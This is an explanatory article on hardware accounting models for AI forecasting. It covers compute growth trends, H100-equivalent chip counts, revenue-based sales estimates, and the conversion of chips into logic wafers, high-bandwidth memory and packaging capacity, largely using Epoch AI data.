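# Hardware accounting models in AI forecasting: computing power, memory, electricity and chip supply

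## What a hardware accounting model counts

A hardware accounting model estimates how much computing equipment for artificial intelligence (AI) the world can make, install and power by a given date. Forecasters use such models because most forecasts of AI progress assume growth in computing power, or "compute". Developers have improved AI systems largely by using more compute to train them. A forecast that extends this growth to 2030 implies, even if this is unstated, that factories can make enough hardware and power stations can supply enough electricity to run it. Forecasters can use an accounting model to check whether the hardware they assume can exist by the stated date.

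Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, worked through such a case with figures from 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued to 2030, a single run would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 5,000 times as many as Meta used for its Llama 3.1 405B model. A run of that size would need almost 20 million chips as fast as the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time. No developer gets the world's entire output, and if one could get a fifth of it, manufacturers would have to supply about 100 million such chips. Forecast H100 shipments for 2024 were 1.5 to 2 million.

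For the forecast to hold, manufacturers would have to build enough to close this wide gap, and Epoch AI concluded that they probably could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If existing growth rates continue, training compute in 2030 would be 10,000 times that of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, while trends and technical possibilities in chip production could support 100,000 times.

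### Accounting and trend lines

An accounting model tracks physical quantities (chips, wafers, gigabytes, watts) through identities, which are equations that hold by definition. The simplest is that the stock at year end equals the opening stock plus additions minus retirements. The usual alternative is to extrapolate a past growth rate. This is easy and often works for a while, but it doesn't model the factories that produce the hardware.

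*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental burden of AI video, uses a model that leaves out supply constraints, as the paper acknowledges. In its "mass adoption" scenario, the volume of generated video grows 60-fold over 2026–2030, and the fleet of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) grows with it. The paper also reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips already took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, both of which their chips need. They have little room to increase that share, so most further growth has to come from new production lines, which take years to build. The scenario's fleet keeps growing in the meantime. In an accounting model, chip output would level off at the limit of the existing packaging and memory lines, then rise again as new ones opened. The video fleet could still grow for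 a time by taking GPUs from other uses, but the modeller would then have to say which uses shrink.

Growth trends can also change without any warning in the earlier data. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that new chips add each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Over two years, the 2023 rate would have produced a 36-fold increase, while the actual rate produces about a sixfold increase.

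Hardware accounting still requires extrapolation, because forecasters have to assume how fast the number of packaging lines will grow. Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030 used a range of 30% to 100% a year for growth in GPU production, which compounds to an increase of about 5 to 64 times over six years. The advantage is that forecasters can compare an assumption about packaging lines with building sites, equipment orders and suppliers' spending.

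### From wafer to powered data centre

*How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) describes the manufacturing steps. A designer such as Nvidia spends a year or more on the circuit, then sends the layout to a fabrication plant, or fab. For the most advanced chips, the fab nearly always belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. The fab starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, and builds up the circuits in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it through a patterned mask and etch away the uncovered material. The wafer stays whole through hundreds of these steps, so analysts state fab capacity in wafers per month.

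A second facility cuts the wafer into rectangular dies and tests them. One wafer yields dozens of usable logic dies for AI chips. The logic die does the arithmetic, but it needs a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Advanced packaging provides the short, dense connections between logic and memory. TrendForce's *Advanced packaging market trends* describes two stages in TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Machines first bond the dies onto an interposer, a thin silicon layer full of dense wiring, and then bond the interposer onto the package's base. A packaging failure is expensive because the plant throws away the working logic die and memory along with the spoiled package.

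An AI chip normally means the finished package. Assemblers mount it on a circuit board with power-delivery parts and put several boards into a server, which also contains ordinary processors to manage the work, plus network links to other servers. Servers go into racks, and racks into a data centre, which supplies cooling and electricity. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI puts its peak demand at 1,700 watts, including its share of the supporting hardware, cooling and power distribution. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts of installed power.

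Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the chain further back, from deployed models through chips and electricity to refined minerals such as gallium. Readers need to know where a count starts and stops before using its totals. Epoch AI's count of AI chip components covers logic, memory and packaging but leaves out servers, networking, cooling and power, so it may include chips that are in storage with no server available for them.

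### The basic terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Analysts measure an amount of computing work in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). In an example from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, 1,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, run for two months at 30% of their peak speed and perform on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed.

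Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. The same chips can often do both, so a forecaster has to divide the world total of computing power between the two uses to get a figure for training.

A stock is an amount that exists at a date, and a flow is an amount added or removed over a period. If 10 million chips are running in January, and 6 million are added and 1 million are retired during the year, the stock in December is 15 million. The stock would keep growing even if the flow of new chips stayed at 6 million a year, as long as fewer than 6 million were retired each year. The stock and the flow can also grow at different rates in the same year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled, while the amount newly installed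 was 2.7 times that of 2024.

Capacity is the most a plant could make in a period, and production is what it did make. Converting a capacity in wafers into a number of chips requires the yield, which is the share of finished dies or packages that work. In the methodology for its components data, Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50–85% for advanced logic dies, with lower yields for larger dies, and 95–99% for the more mature kind of CoWoS packaging.

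Lead time is the delay between ordering hardware, or deciding to add capacity, and receiving the output. The Epoch AI article on lead times estimates about half a year for buying tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years for an ordinary large data centre and four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. These delays can shift a forecast by years. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and on that trend the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If every tenfold increase in scale adds a year of lead time, which was the article's best guess, the date becomes 2035. That guess is uncertain, and a determined buyer can sometimes build much faster than is typical, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

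The binding constraint is the input that would raise total output if it alone increased. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* looks for it by comparing the shares of each input's supply that AI chip designers use. In 2025, the four big designers took over 90% of packaging capacity and HBM but only about 12% of advanced logic, which suggests that packaging and memory were limiting production. However, manufacturers produce HBM almost entirely for AI chips, so AI chip designers would take most of it even in a year of glut. A high share is better evidence when suppliers also report that they have sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out.

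### The general form of an input limit

Suppose that each chip needs a fixed amount of every input. Then the supply of each input, divided by the amount one chip needs, gives the number of chips which that input would allow. The smallest of these numbers is the limit on output for the period:

output = min(S₁ ÷ a₁, S₂ ÷ a₂, …, Sₙ ÷ aₙ)

Here S is the supply of an input during the period and a is the amount of that input used per chip. S must include only what chip designers can get, which for logic wafers is less than world production because phone and computer makers buy most of them.

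With invented round numbers for one year:

| Input | Supply in the year | Needed per chip | Chips it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 200,000 wafers | 1/50 of a wafer | 10 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | 600 million GB | 100 GB | 6 million |
| Packaging | 400,000 wafers | 1/20 of a wafer | 8 million |

Memory limits output to 6 million chips, so doubling the packaging lines would add nothing. Raising the memory supply by a quarter would lift output to 7.5 million, but doubling it would lift output only to 8 million, the most the packaging lines can handle. Lower yield increases the memory used per working chip. If one package in ten fails and its memory is lost, each working chip uses 111 GB instead of 100, and output drops from 6 million to 5.4 million.

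The amount of memory per chip also changes with the design. If the invented chip had 150 GB, the same factories could make only 4 million, though each might do more work. Nvidia's designs have gained memory, from 141 GB in the H200 to 288 GB in the later B300. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points to chips that avoid the HBM bottleneck by relying on SRAM, a fast memory built into the logic die, so a forecaster who counted only HBM would miss them.

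A hardware accounting model has to include the amount of each input as well as its growth rate. A calculator on a Stanford course page compares growth rates, with a slider for the annual growth of each layer of the AI hardware stack, but the slowest-growing input does not limit growth while it has spare capacity. In its study of growth to 2030, Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer production to grow by only 5–20% a year, far more slowly than GPU production. It did not treat wafers as the main limit, because the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre production process, which makes them.

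Prices are a poor substitute too. Akimitsu shows that an increase in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a steep rise in its price would barely make the chip more expensive. But if the gallium supply stopped, nobody could make the chip.

### Produced, producible and announced

News reports and even some forecasts mix up figures for what factories made, what they could make, and what somebody intends them to make.

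Past production usually has to be estimated. Akimitsu grades figures as measured, derived, modelled or proxy according to how directly anyone observed them, and much of what analysts know about AI chips is not measured. TSMC, for instance, does not publish its packaging capacity. Sales figures can also understate production. Epoch AI estimates that 600,000 to 700,000 finished Nvidia H20 chips were left without a buyer when the United States restricted their export in April 2025. A count of sales would leave out those chips, even though making them used wafers, memory and packaging.

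An estimate of what factories could make always depends on a condition, and readers can mistake it for a prediction if the condition is left out. Epoch AI calculated that the compute available by 2030 might be about ten times its main estimate if TSMC gave all of its most advanced capacity to GPUs. Phone makers would then get none of that capacity, and packaging and memory production would have to keep up.

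Announcements range from funded production lines to hopes. In early 2024, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, but investors and chipmakers doubted that he could. TSMC's packaging plans from the same period were more realistic. Projections had the company reaching 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, and benchmarks that Epoch AI later collected put it at 35,000 to 40,000.

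Those benchmarks put capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The four big designers used about 84% of the supply in that year's last quarter, which is the closest figure to actual production. The remainder may be idle lines, other customers or error in the estimate. The benchmark for the end of 2026 was an expectation at the time, of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Multiplying 100,000 by twelve to estimate 2026 output treats the capacity expected in December as production for every month of the year. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 100,000, it averages 85,000 a month, so this shortcut overstates even the year's capacity by nearly a fifth.

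Forecasters should also check whether suppliers have spent money to match buyers' announcements. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, although the AI building boom began in late 2022. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years, because TSMC must build new cleanrooms before it can make more wafers.

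## Counting computing power: chips sold, chips in use and H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power. Google's TPU v5e, a cheap chip for running trained models, performs about a fifth as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100, while the newer TPU v7 performs 2.3 times as many as the H100. Forecasters who use H100-equivalents must also choose whether to count the chips sold in a period, all the chips sold so far or the chips still in use, because these totals grow at different rates.

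### The H100-equivalent

The usual definition of the H100-equivalent (H100e) comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of the AI chips that five large designers have sold:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means dense 8-bit operations per second, where each number is stored in eight binary digits. Epoch AI chose this compact format because large developers now widely use it for both training and inference. "Dense" excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros. By this definition, a million TPU v7s equal 2.3 million H100e.

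Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists both the number of chips and their H100e. For most of the chips below, the weight is the H100e divided by the number of chips. The prices are rough averages. For Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, the prices are what each company pays its suppliers.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | $2,700 |
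| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | $4,100 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | $12,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | $4,000 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | $12,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | $12,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | $25,000 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | $12,500 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | $20,000 |

Epoch AI picked the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A recent total in H100e therefore consists mostly of other chips, and the number of physical chips can be much larger or smaller than that total.

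### From company revenue to chip counts

Chip designers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates these sales, using a different method for each designer.

Estimates of Nvidia's chip sales start from revenue. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, the company reported $102.3 billion from AI computing products, all but a few per cent of it from hardware. Nvidia's comments to investors suggest that the H100 and its close relative the H200 made up about 80% of hardware sales, or about $79 billion. Dividing by an average price of about $28,000 gives 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI does this calculation quarter by quarter and gets about 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

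The price is the least certain input in this calculation. You et al. use a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for that year, which would put the simple estimate between 2.5 million and 3.2 million. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other components. You et al. account for such uncertainties with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

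Nvidia's shipment figures provide one useful check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Huang counted the two dies in each Blackwell package as separate chips, so his 6 million is 3 million by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, a combined total within about 2% of Huang's adjusted total.

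That agreement is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because the Hopper estimate is partly fitted to Nvidia's disclosure. When Epoch AI corrected an error in its code, the estimate rose above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate back to nearly where it had been. The Blackwell estimate, which was 15% too low, is a better guide to the model's accuracy.

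Counting Google's TPU chips takes an extra step, because Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom and publishes neither the volume nor the price. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and custom AI chips made up 65–70% of that. After subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, You and colleagues attribute $7–7.5 billion to Google. They estimate the price of each TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin, which they put at about 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

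The conversion to computing power depends heavily on which TPUs Google bought. If it had spent all $7 billion on the v5e, it would have received 2.6 million chips, equivalent to about 0.5 million H100e. The same money would have bought 1.7 million v6e chips, equivalent to 1.6 million H100e. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the mix of TPU models and Broadcom's margins, which raised its estimates of Google's spending by 3%, the number of chips by 5% and their computing power by 36%.

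AMD's revenue needs similar treatment, because the company reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors. The estimate for Amazon starts from satellite images and company statements, which indicate about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses that serve the AI developer Anthropic. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150% in the quarter after these campuses came online, which suggests the campuses held more than half of the rented fleet. After allowing for Amazon's own use, Epoch AI estimated a total of 2.5 million chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

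Huawei's numbers come from outside analysts, who disagree. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 Ascend chips, whereas the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that year is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which is much narrower than the fourfold gap between the two chip counts. Notes in the database warn against taking Huawei's intervals too literally.

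The 90% intervals for most chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, whose chips account for over 60% of the total computing power, and least confident about Amazon.

The total was more than 15 million H100e when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared on 8 January 2026. If it has since doubled every nine months, it reached roughly 30 million by the end of September. This extrapolation fits the scale of recent sales. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It shipped 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, and the computing power shipped doubled because newer models made up a larger share.

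### Stock, sales and retirement

The 15 million figure is the total that the five designers sold in the period the database covers. To get the stock in use, a forecaster has to subtract chips that have been retired.

If every chip lasts exactly L years, the chips retired this year are those added L years ago, and the stock equals all the chips added in the last L years. You et al. consider a life of three to six years likely, though analysts dispute the exact figure. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals because it expects them to have made little difference so far.

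A short calculation supports this. Suppose that sales have always grown by a factor g each year. If this year's sales are S, last year's were S/g, the year before's were S/g², and so on. The sum of all these terms is S × g/(g − 1). The sales made more than n years ago form the same series, with every term divided by gⁿ. They therefore make up a share g⁻ⁿ of the total, and the last n years make up the rest:

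share of all sales made in the last n years = 1 − g⁻ⁿ

| Most recent years counted | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales grow 1.25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 74% |

If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a fleet whose chips last six years is only 6% larger than one whose chips last three. If they grow 1.25-fold a year, it is about 50% larger. A forecaster can therefore ignore the dispute over chip lifetimes while sales grow rapidly, but has to take a position on it in any scenario where growth slows for long.

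Actual sales fit the fast-growth case. Epoch AI recorded sales of about 1.6 million H100e in 2022 and 2023 combined, roughly a tenth of the January 2026 total. If owners had scrapped all those chips, more than 13 million H100e would have remained.

The stock can grow faster than sales for years, because each year's sales add to the existing stock. The example below uses invented figures and starts from a stock of 5 million H100e. Sales grow 2.5-fold in years 2 and 3 and by 25% a year after that, and no chips are retired.

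| Year | Growth in sales | Sold (million H100e) | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7× | 10 | 15 | 3.0× |
| 2 | 2.5× | 25 | 40 | 2.7× |
| 3 | 2.5× | 62.5 | 102.5 | 2.6× |
| 4 | 1.25× | 78 | 181 | 1.8× |
| 5 | 1.25× | 98 | 278 | 1.5× |
| 6 | 1.25× | 122 | 400 | 1.4× |

While sales grow a steady 2.5-fold each year, the stock's growth gradually falls towards the same rate. In year 4, after the slowdown, the stock still grows by about 80% while sales grow by 25%, so projecting sales from the stock's growth would give far too high a number.

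Retirements would change this example only slightly at first. If chips lasted four years, those sold by the end of year 2 would all be retired by the end of year 6, removing 40 million of the 400 million H100e. If sales kept growing by 25% a year, the retired share of all computing power sold would eventually reach about 40%.

### Why Epoch AI's growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. On 29 October 2026 it reported growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Over four years, the first rate compounds to 119-fold growth and the second to 39-fold, so a forecaster needs to know why they differ.

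Both the January and October rates describe the computing power sold each quarter. The wording of the January finding, "total available computing capacity", suggests a stock, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted the trend to quarterly sales.

The two trends cover different periods. The January trend combines the sixfold growth of 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia brought out the H100, with the slower growth that followed. The records add up to about 91,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the same quarter of 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3-fold a year.

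The January records already showed the slower growth. Between the first and third quarters of 2024, sales rose from 0.92 million to 1.36 million H100e, or about 2.2-fold a year. Growth therefore slowed around the start of 2024, not between the two publications. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives the January estimate a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and the October rate is just below it. The two estimates don't conflict, because the interval is for a single rate across the whole period and doesn't allow for a change partway through.

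Part of the January growth may also come from how Epoch AI built its database. The records for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in the first quarter of 2024, when those companies contributed about 232,000 of the 925,000 H100e. The earlier totals leave out chips they had already sold. If the January trend used these totals unadjusted, the one-third jump from adding the three companies would have raised the fitted rate from about 3 to roughly 3.3. The October trend starts in 2024 and avoids the problem.

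Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next chips, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. A growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is the better starting point for forecasting near-term sales, since the older rate depends on a surge that has ended.

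Other quantities have doubled at the same rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, as developers put more chips into each machine and the chips became faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months. These trends describe the largest individual sites, and they can continue while world sales slow if developers concentrate more of their chips in one place.

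### Hard cases for the unit and the count

The choice of number format usually has little effect on a chip's value in H100e, because most chips roughly double their speed when the numbers are half as long, which leaves their speed relative to the H100 unchanged. But a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 counts for only half as much in H100e as it would in a 16-bit comparison. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed.

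Analysts can make a larger error by mixing number formats. The Federal Reserve (2026) measures AI clusters in 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. A cluster with 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second equals about 100,000 H100e, but dividing by the 8-bit speed would wrongly give 50,000.

Rated peak speed may also differ from what chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes this about Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power by rated speed. H100e may understate the usefulness of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The H20 costs about $80,000 per H100e, compared with $25,000 for the H100, partly because Chinese buyers had few alternatives and partly because it has fast memory, which H100e ignores. Epoch AI also built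 an index that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI aims to track chips that are delivered and ready to install, so chips that a customer has received but not yet switched on count in full. The gap between the delivered and installed stock depends on how fast sales grow and how long installation takes. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and installation takes three months, the installed stock equals the delivered stock of three months earlier, which is about 20% smaller. A six-month delay makes it 37% smaller. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, but if the delay lengthened, for example because data centres were waiting for electricity, usable computing power would grow more slowly even if sales didn't change.

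The count also omits some chip designers. Meta spent about $1 billion with Broadcom in 2024, roughly a seventh of what Google spent there, and the database leaves out any Meta-designed AI chips that this money bought. Epoch AI also does not count Nvidia's L40, a less powerful data-centre chip, so the model treats L40 revenue as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. If that was right, the model would have overcounted H100s by between 65,000 and 100,000, against a total of about 890,000 for the year.

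### Counting chips at the border

Revenue figures contain little information about where chips end up. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a second database, the AI Chip Imports explorer, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power. In these estimates, the United States accounts for 72% of the computing power added since 2022 and China for about 10%, including chips made in China.

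Governments collect customs records independently of what chip companies choose to disclose. The records are also frequent. For example, the Federal Reserve has published a monthly series of world AI-related imports that starts in January 2022. But customs records are much worse than revenue at identifying the product. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* points out that the international product codes it uses group AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and computers. The records also give values in dollars, so a rise in prices can look like a rise in quantity. And a server that passes through two countries on its way to a data centre can appear as an import in both.

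Importing and exporting countries' records of the same trade also sometimes disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Smuggling is one possible explanation. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would count less than a sixth of the trade that China's records show.

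The two databases work best together, with revenue data giving the world total and customs data giving each country's share. Applying those shares to the extrapolated total of 30 million H100e would put about 22 million in the United States and 3 million in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a similar figure for China, about 2.8 million H100e, by adding up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power that Chinese firms use remotely. A separate estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models, was nearly the same.

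ChinaTalk's figure matches the customs-based one partly by luck. ChinaTalk includes chips in other countries that Chinese firms use over the internet, whereas a customs count assigns those chips to the country where they are located. ChinaTalk also says it is confident in its number only to within an order of magnitude.

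## Wafers and packaging: tracing chips back to factory capacity

A count of finished chips doesn't show whether manufacturers could have made more of them. Chips differ in the size of their logic dies and packages, so a million of one type can take several times as much factory capacity as a million of another. Epoch AI's chip components model, released in 2026, converts chips into the wafers and packaging they used and compares the result with world supply. The *AI chip components documentation* gives the example of US rules on exporting Nvidia's H200 to China, which require evidence that the exports won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. The model can be used to test such a claim.

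Epoch AI's model starts from quarterly chip sales. It assigns each chip's inputs to the earlier quarter when factories used them, then adds unsold chips, both finished and in production. It multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each part in one chip (the bill of materials), then divides by the world's supply of that part to get the share of supply used. The model covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

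### Converting chips into wafers

Epoch AI uses one formula for logic and another for packaging:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

If a chip contains two dies, the first formula uses the number of pairs of dies per wafer. Packaging yield appears in both formulas because a failed package destroys the dies inside it.

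An order of one million Nvidia B200s, the main successor to the H100 and H200, can serve as an example. Epoch AI's breakdown of the chip's cost gives most of the inputs. Each B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each. Between 40% and 70% of the dies work, most likely 60%. Between 65% and 95% of the packages work, so 80% is a reasonable middle value.

Geometry gives the other two inputs. Epoch AI allows for a 3 mm margin at the edge of a 300 mm wafer, which leaves a usable circle 294 mm across. Dividing its area by 800 mm² gives 85, and a standard correction for incomplete dies around the rim lowers this to about 62, enough for 31 chips. For packaging, Epoch AI lays out the dies and memory stacks, each stack 11 mm square, to find the size of the interposer beneath them. Two B200 dies with four stacks on either side need a square of roughly 55 mm, and 15 such squares fit on a wafer. The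 formulas then give:

logic wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (31 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 67,000

packaging wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (15 × 0.8) ≈ 83,000

Other yields from Epoch AI's ranges change the answer considerably:

| Die yield | Packaging yield | Logic wafers | Packaging wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 67,000 | 83,000 |
| 40% | 80% | 101,000 | 83,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 58,000 | 83,000 |
| 60% | 65% | 83,000 | 103,000 |
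| 60% | 95% | 57,000 | 70,000 |

In the central case, the million chips would use about 13% of the world's 2025 packaging supply but less than 2% of its advanced logic wafers. Even at the worst die yield in the table, the logic share stays below 3%.

The low packaging yield figures are probably out of date. Blackwell chips such as the B200 use a newer form of CoWoS that had problems at first, but a design change fixed the problems by late 2024. Chippub's *Chips getting bigger and bigger* (2026) reports a TSMC vice president's claim that yields are above 98% even on packages larger than the B200's. TSMC has an interest in quoting a high number, but if the figure is right, the million B200s would need only about 68,000 packaging wafers.

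### Estimating the supply

TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process but not the number of wafers it makes, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre (3 nm) process. At $20,000 a wafer, that comes to about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced capacity, so it divides by 0.9 to get a world supply of 445,000. The same method gives 640,000 wafers for the older 5 nm process, which includes the version Nvidia uses for the B200.

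Epoch AI estimates the price of a 3 nm wafer at $17,000 to $22,000, which would put TSMC's output for the quarter between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers.

SemiAnalysis has its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments, and Epoch AI's are higher in every quarter of 2025:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
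| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

The last column divides TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer count. If that count is right, TSMC's average price per wafer was above $20,000 all year and slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range in two quarters. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may explain the gap, since the real average changes with the mix of customers and process versions. SemiAnalysis's figures are imperfect too. A poster on the SemiWiki forum pointed out that SemiAnalysis's charts show 3 nm capacity falling for most of 2025 while shipments rose.

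Assuming a fixed wafer price will cause larger errors if TSMC raises its prices. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reports that the company planned to raise prices by up to 15% in late 2026. A modeller who still assumed $20,000 per wafer after a 15% rise would count 15% too many wafers.

Epoch AI estimates TSMC's monthly packaging capacity by drawing a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. The midpoints of those estimates are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a year later, so the line rises by about 2,700 a month. Adding up January to March gives about 129,000 wafers for the first quarter of 2025.

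New packaging lines don't open so smoothly, which affects quarterly results. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of packaging supply in that first quarter. If new lines had opened a little early, raising average capacity from 43,000 to 48,000 wafers a month, the same chips would have used about 89%. Annual totals are less sensitive to such timing.

The logic supply figure counts wafers that TSMC shipped, while the packaging supply figure counts what its lines could have processed. Idle capacity therefore lowers the designers' share of packaging but not their share of logic.

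### Why sales miscount the inputs

Chip companies record a sale weeks after the factories have made the chips. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about 10 weeks before the sale, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before it. A quarter has 13 weeks, so for chips sold in a given quarter, the model assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers to the previous quarter and 3/13 to the same quarter. For packaging, it assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter.

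Amazon's Trainium2 shows the effect. Epoch AI estimates sales of 335,000 chips in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next. During that last quarter, factories therefore finished logic wafers for about 377,000 chips:

(10/13 × 390,000) + (3/13 × 335,000) ≈ 377,000

The same method gives an intake of about 372,000 for packaging lines. Using the quarter's sales instead would understate both logic and packaging use by about a tenth, and the error grows as sales grow faster. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the error is 16% for logic and 13% for packaging.

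Each lag starts at the point where the supply figures count the chip. TSMC records revenue when it ships a completed wafer, so the model counts logic at completion. A package takes up capacity while it moves through the line, so the model counts packaging when the chip enters the line.

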